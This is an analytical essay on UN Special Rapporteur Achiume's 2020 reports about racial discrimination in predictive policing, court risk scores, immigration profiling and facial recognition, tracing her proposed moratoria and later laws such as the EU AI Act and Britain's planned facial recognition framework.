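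The difficulty with predictive policing is its accuracy. The R Street Institute, whose overview covers a 2025 workshop at the US National Academies, finds that results shrink as tests become more rigorous. A randomised trial of a police-built model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. A 2024 review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction, and only six met its highest standard of evidence. The institute still recommends that police adopt such tools "with caution", and workshop participants stressed that a good forecast achieves nothing unless police respond to it well.

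It is most favourable to risk terrain modelling, which looks for features of a place that are associated with crime, such as vacant buildings, bus stops and liquor stores. In Newark, New Jersey, this method linked aggravated assaults to vacant lots, and local groups turned some of the lots into well-lit green spaces. Crime records still help to determine which features count as risky, so Achiume's objection to the data still applies. But the method weakens the feedback loop, because better lighting does not generate arrests that are then fed into the model as new crimes.

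### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

Predictions about people carry a more personal risk because an error affects a particular individual. Achiume's example is the Gangs Violence Matrix, which London's Metropolitan Police started in 2012. The force could list someone as a gang member on the basis of reliable intelligence from more than one source. It then scored them on violence and weapons offences and on intelligence that they were involved in or at risk from gang violence, and graded them red, amber or green (Metropolitan Police). Officers shared the information with job centres, housing associations and schools. Some people on the list said that police had stopped and searched them 200 times, and others said up to 1,000 times.

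Achiume points out that 78% of those on the Matrix were Black, while by the police's own figures, 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence were Black. The gap is large enough that the burden was on the police to explain it. But it does not measure discrimination, because the two groups are different. The Matrix covered gang members, including some whom the police considered potential victims, and people can commit serious youth violence without belonging to a gang. If gang members in London were more often Black than other violent young people, some gap would appear even on a fair list. The 27% also comes from the police, so if their records overstate Black people's share of crime, as Achiume's general argument suggests, the true gap was wider.

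Better evidence came in October 2022, two years after her report, when the London mayor's policing office compared the Matrix with records of offenders and victims and found that young Black males were over-represented relative to both. The force itself says that ethnicity "could not be ruled out" as a cause (Metropolitan Police). The data protection regulator had already issued an enforcement notice over the list in 2018, and by February 2020 the police had removed nearly 490 people against whom there was little or no evidence of a gang link, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor's intervention results in overhaul of Met's Gangs Matrix* (2020).

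The police had defended the Matrix with a study of 7,000 people who had been on it. Their convictions, cautions and warnings rose before officers listed them, fell sharply once they were on the list, and kept falling after they came off. The force inferred that the Matrix "saves lives", but the inference is weak because officers tended to add people when their offending was at its peak, and offending usually falls from a peak whatever the police do. Only a comparison with similar people who were not listed could separate the effect of listing from the fall that would have happened anyway.

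In 2022 the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group Unjust UK challenged the Matrix in court. The police settled before the hearing, promised a redesign and removed more than 1,100 people, nearly two thirds of the list (Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*). Liberty, which represented the claimants, says in *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024) that the force conceded the Matrix was unlawful. In its own account, the force mentions only a "legal agreement". When it closed the Matrix on 13 February 2024, it acknowledged concerns about racial disproportionality, unlike the LAPD when it ended PredPol.

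The force now uses the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people mainly on crime reports of serious violence, whether or not they belong to a gang, and cuts each report's score by a third every 12 months. The Metropolitan Police argue that this lets them concentrate on the most dangerous people and prevent deaths. They also no longer share the list with other agencies. These changes address several complaints about the Matrix, but the disparity remains. Ffrench and Whitfield report that 67% of the people on the new list were Black in May 2024. They call the tool racially discriminatory and say the police have not explained the figure. Katrina Ffrench founded Unjust UK, so she is not a neutral observer. As with the 78%, the fair comparison would be with everyone who commits the kinds of violence that the tool scores.

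American lists performed no better. A newspaper found that 85% of the people with the highest scores on Chicago's list were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence. RAND Corporation researchers found that an early version did not reduce gun violence, and that people on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. Chicago dropped it in 2019. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people, including children, whom an algorithm had flagged. In a 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office ended the programme permanently and admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights. R Street Institute contrasts these cases with focused deterrence, in which police warn a few high-risk people and also offer them help. Most evaluations of that approach found less violence, so the same kind of list can do good or harm depending on how police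 use it.

### Risk scores in American courts

Several US states use risk scores at every stage of criminal justice, including sentencing. Achiume objects that the scores often draw on prior arrests, a parent's criminal record and the defendant's postcode. In her view, these factors reflect poverty and policing more than what the defendant has done.

Arrests depend on policing as well as offending. Suppose two people each commit five offences, but police make an arrest for one offence in five in the first person's neighbourhood and two in five in the second's. On average, the second person will have two arrests to the first person's one, and a higher score for the same behaviour. Checking the score against later arrests would not expose the fault, because if both keep offending equally, the second is more likely to be arrested again. Ensign and colleagues suspect a feedback problem here too,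 because courts learn whether prisoners reoffend only if they release them.

Achiume also quotes researchers who say the data predict police presence and "racialized disadvantage" better than they predict a person's behaviour. She gives no figures for this, and past offending may still help a court predict future offending. She also does not compare the scores with the decisions of judges without software, who see the same arrest record and may weigh it just as heavily. Her evidence supports removing inputs that defendants cannot control, such as a parent's record, but does not settle whether judges are fairer without the scores.

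### Gang allegations and automatic detention

In the November report, Achiume extends the argument to US immigration enforcement, where officials search social media for signs of gang membership. In one case, the Department of Homeland Security cited a Facebook photograph of a young immigrant in a Chicago Bulls hat as evidence that he belonged to a gang. The immigration court denied him bond and rejected his applications for asylum and permanent residence, and the government deported him to a country where he feared for his life. Achiume does not report what other evidence the court had. As she describes it, an official, not an algorithm, made the mistake of treating a basketball team's hat as incriminating, which would be a mistake however the government found the photograph.

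The government had been testing automated profiling of social media since at least 2016. It also considered software to assess whether visa applicants would become a "positively contributing member of society" or intended to commit crimes or terrorist attacks. No record measures a person's contribution to society, so developers would have had to pick a stand-in, as the makers of the hospital algorithm did when they used cost to measure need. Terrorism poses a different problem because it is rare. If one applicant in a million planned an attack and the software were right 99% of the time, then among ten million applicants it would flag about ten attackers and 100,000 innocent people.

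Achiume warns that predictive models in immigration enforcement are prone to the same feedback loops as those in policing. She cites the campaign group Mijente for this and gives no measured example. She also writes that visa algorithms were "currently in use" in Britain, but she cites a web page on which the group that sued over one of them announced that the Home Office would abandon it.

Her most striking case is an American risk assessment tool whose algorithm, according to a submission from Minority Rights Group International, was set to recommend detention for every immigrant, whatever their criminal history. Because the recommendation was always the same, it predicted nothing about individual immigrants, and cleaner data could not have improved it. But the tool could make a policy of detaining everyone look like a series of individual assessments.

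## The restrictions she asked for and what governments have done since

Achiume criticised crime forecasting but did not ask governments to ban it by name in either of her 2020 reports. Her main demand in the June report is that public authorities complete a human rights impact assessment before they adopt a system. The assessment studies how the system would affect people's rights, above all racial equality. She says governments must make these assessments compulsory and give representatives of marginalised racial and ethnic groups a real part in them.

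She adds that prevention may "sometimes" require outright bans on public authorities' use of a technology "until the risk of their harm is sufficiently mitigated". A ban that ends when a condition is met is effectively a moratorium. Her example is San Francisco, which in May 2019 became the first major American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. It fits her description poorly, because the ordinance set no condition for lifting the ban.

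### How her wording changed

| Occasion in 2020 | Measure | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| June report | Compulsory assessments; "sometimes" bans on use by public authorities | When the risk is sufficiently mitigated |
| 15 July, presenting that report | Outright prohibition "in some cases" | Not stated |
| 15 July, replying to states | Immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technologies | When robust human rights safeguards are in place |
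| November report | Compulsory assessments; the same moratorium plus procurement, for border and immigration enforcement; bans "in some cases" | Moratorium: when safeguards are in place. Bans: no end stated |
| November, press interview | Moratorium on surveillance technologies | When the harms are understood and mitigated |

Achiume was more direct in speech than in writing. In her June report she wrote that a ban "may" be necessary, but on 15 July UN News quoted her as saying that some discriminatory effects "will require" one. She went furthest later that afternoon, when she "joined the call of others" for a moratorium, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Begins Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2020). David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, had called for one in 2019, but only for privately developed surveillance tools, and his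 main concern was spyware. The UN summary of Achiume's remarks mentions no such limit, though it may have left out a qualification.

In the November report, Achiume confined the moratorium to border and immigration enforcement. The limit is easy to miss because it appears in the sentence introducing her list of obligations, not in the item on the moratorium. Citing the report as a demand to suspend police facial recognition therefore overstates its scope. Her interview with The Guardian that month was also about borders.

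Her other demands do not depend on a ban. Public bodies should use only systems that independent experts can audit, and she cites Canada's rules for the public sector as a first step. Racial and ethnic minorities should hold real decision-making power over technology, which she contrasts with "tokenism". States should place binding duties on companies, because relying on companies to regulate themselves is "an abdication of State responsibility". Victims of discrimination should receive restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, an acknowledgement of the wrong and guarantees that it will not happen again. She says Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba should help provide these reparations.

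In the November report, she said states should ban border technology that "cannot meet" the standards of anti-discrimination law. She set a stricter test for two UN bodies, the refugee agency UNHCR and the International Organization for Migration. They should refuse any technology that "cannot be shown to meet" those standards, which means a lack of evidence is enough to rule it out. She also wanted refugees and migrants to be able to hold both bodies directly accountable.

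### The civil society statement

Campaigners asked for more than Achiume did. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published the *Joint civil society statement* (2020) on 15 July, the day she presented the June report. The published text named six organisations, including Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, and one legal scholar. Access Now (2020), a digital rights group that also signed, later wrote that 84 organisations and individuals had joined it in the statement.

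The signatories presented their points as recommendations from the June report, but their first demand is not in it. They wanted an outright ban on any technology that has had or will have "significant racially discriminatory impacts", and they included facial recognition, emotion-reading software and "so-called predictive analytics". They also argued that some technologies may always harm racial groups unequally, however accurate they become. They accepted gradual regulation in some contexts. Achiume wants states to collect data broken down by race, but the signatories were more cautious because governments and others can use such data to target the people it describes.

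The signatories congratulated Achiume on joining the call for a moratorium on private surveillance tools. The final text of the June report contains no such call, so they most likely meant her spoken reply that afternoon. If so, they either finished the statement after she spoke or knew what she would say. The Council had an advance version of the report, and an earlier draft may have included the call, but that is a guess.

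### How states replied

Governments said little about surveillance in July 2020. *Tackling Racial Discrimination Related to Emerging Digital Technology* (Brusco, 2020), an account for a Geneva campaign group, reports that the European Union asked Achiume what the first priority should be. She answered that it was combating structural and indirect discrimination. Burkina Faso, speaking for the African states, agreed with her that technology affects racial groups unequally and stressed the responsibility of corporations, especially those in rich countries. Another speaker, whom UN Geneva does not name, complained that the countries where the largest companies are based were the ones opposing binding rules for them.

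Australia asked for examples of effective "co-design and co-implementation" with minorities (DFAT). It was a fair question about a practice Achiume wants to make compulsory, but neither account of her replies records an answer. Although Achiume had wanted to move beyond the subject of online hate, Norway's delegate asked about it in *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2020).

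None of these accounts shows a state taking a position on the moratorium. That is weak evidence of what states thought, because Achiume joined the call for it in her last remarks of the day and only non-governmental organisations spoke when the debate resumed. Some of them raised police facial recognition and its false matches, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Hears Oral Update on Georgia and Holds Interactive Dialogue* (2020).

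The replies were sharper on 4 October 2021, when Achiume presented a further report on digital borders and repeated the demand. Geneva Centre's *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2021) records that the EU regretted her failure to acknowledge its governments' "extraordinary efforts". She replied that the report's tenor reflected what was happening at the EU's borders. Belgium disputed her statement that it extracted private data, and India called her references to it "baseless and unreliable".

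One speaker, whom UN Geneva's *Special Rapporteur on Contemporary Forms of Racism Calls for a Moratorium* (2021) does not name, made a more serious objection. The speaker accepted Achiume's central recommendation but said that very few cases in the report showed racial discrimination, and that most involved the permissible distinction between citizens and non-citizens.

The law gives this objection some support. Article 1(2) of the racial discrimination convention excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens. In February 2021 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, that "national origin" in the convention does not include current nationality. One of Achiume's examples is the automated passport gates at Dublin airport, which are open only to citizens of certain countries, most of them affluent and predominantly white. A Black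 French citizen can use the gates and a white Serbian citizen cannot, so the rule sorts people by passport, even though its effect has a racial pattern.

Achiume had anticipated this objection, writing that the violations "cannot be dismissed as permissible distinctions". The committee that monitors the convention is closer to her view, and holds that treating non-citizens differently must still be proportionate to a legitimate aim. The objection also does not apply to software that makes more errors on darker faces regardless of nationality, or to policing that affects a country's own citizens.

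### What would end a moratorium?

Achiume says the root of the problem is political, social and economic, but a moratorium need not last until societies stop being racist, which would make it a permanent ban. Her November report lists safeguards that a parliament could enact while racism persists: checks on a tool's human rights effects that meet the legal ban on racial discrimination, oversight by an independent body, strict laws on privacy and personal data, and openness about how authorities use tools such as facial recognition.

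In the same set of recommendations, however, she writes that the discriminatory effects of digital borders "cannot be redressed" without a fundamental shift away from racist and anti-migrant politics. On that view, the harm would continue without that shift even if a government adopted every safeguard. The two passages could be reconciled if the safeguards end the general moratorium and outright bans cover any technology that still discriminates. Governments would then face the hard decision of which systems to ban, and she does not say how large a racial disparity must be to justify a ban.

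Virginia's law sets a more specific condition. In 2021 the state barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, and a year later it replaced the ban with rules. Police may use an algorithm only if it has achieved at least 98% "true positives" in a NIST test, with "minimal" variation between racial groups. The 98% threshold covers only how often the software finds the right person. It does not limit false matches, where the large racial gaps were, so protection against those gaps depends on the requirement of "minimal" variation, which the law does not quantify.

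The argument for regulating these systems instead of suspending them is that a moratorium also stops the good they do. Police use face searches to identify suspects and missing people, and a camera in the desert can help rescuers as well as border guards. Achiume does not define "surveillance technology", so her moratorium, read literally, would cover ordinary cameras and radar. Policing without the software is not free of prejudice either, because officers also misidentify people and choose whom to stop. If an agency can switch to an algorithm with no measurable racial gap, requiring it to do so removes that particular harm without giving up the tool.

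Regulation works only if the regulator learns what is going wrong, and Britain's regulator did not learn in time about the bias in the police database software. A moratorium gives an agency that wants a tool a reason to produce the evidence, because it cannot use the tool until it does. This is the best argument for Achiume's position, and it does not depend on her wider claim that technology typically makes inequality worse. The argument is stronger for a specific tool with a known fault than for all surveillance technology.

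### Company pauses and UN positions

Three large companies announced limits on facial recognition amid the protests, before the date on Achiume's June report, so the report cannot have prompted them. On 8 June 2020 IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its software, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law grounded in human rights governed it. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI went on selling to police, which illustrates why Achiume did not want to rely on voluntary restraint.

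The most definite claim about her influence comes from Access Now, which wrote that participants were citing her work as they developed a UN General Assembly resolution on privacy that Germany and Brazil led in late 2020. Access Now was an ally that had contributed to both of her reports, and the citations alone don't show that her work changed the resolution's text.

In September 2021 High Commissioner Bachelet called for a moratorium on the sale and use of artificial intelligence that seriously endangers human rights, until adequate safeguards exist, and for a ban on applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Her proposal closely resembles Achiume's, but this does not show that she took it from Achiume, since Bachelet's office had already asked in June 2020 for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests. Access Now described Achiume as echoing the High Commissioner.

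Achiume's position barely changed. In *Racial and xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies*, the final text of the report she had presented that October, Achiume (2021) again called for the border moratorium and raised the possibility of bans. She added a recommendation that states follow new UN guidance on racial profiling by law enforcement, including its advice on artificial intelligence. In 2020 she had told UNHCR to adopt compulsory policies for checking new technology for discrimination, but she now softened this demand and told it to make sure its policies worked.

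Ashwini K.P., who succeeded Achiume in late 2022, also criticised predictive policing in a 2024 report on artificial intelligence and racial discrimination. The EU thanked her for the report in its *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024), a warmer opening than Achiume had received three years earlier.

### The EU's AI Act

By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, whose bans took effect in February 2025. The Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, but with broad exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A national law must permit this, a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand, and the police must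 assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment is close to what Achiume asked for in June 2020, though the Act does not require minorities to help design it.

The Act goes further on predictive policing than either of her reports because it explicitly bans one form of it. The ban covers only predictions that a person will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. It generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, and it probably would not cover a list like London's Gangs Violence Matrix, because officers compiled it partly from reports of actual violence.

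The Act gives migrants less protection. It classes lie detectors and risk assessments in immigration as "high-risk", which allows authorities to use them subject to requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The EU's large migration databases need not comply until the end of 2030. Meanwhile, the EU has expanded its data collection through the Entry/Exit System, which has been recording the faces and fingerprints of non-EU visitors on short stays since October 2025.

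### San Francisco and American law

San Francisco, which Achiume held up as a good example, has loosened its controls on police surveillance, a change Sturm (2026) summarizes in the title *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It*. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which lets police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they seek approval. The ban on facial recognition was still in force that May, when The Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches for them, none of which produced a match. Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that the city's legislature was due to consider a large bill in July 2026 that included a further reduction in oversight.

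Congress has not passed a law specifically governing police facial recognition. In June 2020, a week after the date on Achiume's report, Democratic members introduced a bill to suspend its use by federal agencies. They have since reintroduced the bill, but it has not passed. By the start of 2025, about fifteen states limited police use in some way, for example by requiring a warrant or forbidding arrests based on a match alone. At the border, the government has moved in the opposite direction from what she urged. Since December 2025, a rule has let officials photograph all non-citizens, including young children, when they enter or leave the country.

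### Britain's planned law

Britain has chosen to allow police facial recognition under regulation. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the government a list of what they considered the "minimum, necessary" protections for a law on its use (Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026)). The government set out its plans on 4 November in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). It promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies, and said facial recognition helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year (Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026)).

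A watchdog would provide the independent oversight Achiume asked for. She also wanted the law in place before police used the technology, but they will keep using it while Parliament considers the law. The existing biometrics commissioner supports the plans and wants Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The rules would go into a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales.

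The Home Office is also extending live facial recognition to immigration enforcement, the field in which Achiume asked for a moratorium. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that official documents describe its use for administrative enforcement, with safeguards, and that the campaign group Big Brother Watch opposes the expansion. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag people wrongly. Better face matching would not prevent that, because the software could correctly identify a person whose record wrongly says they have no right to be in the country.
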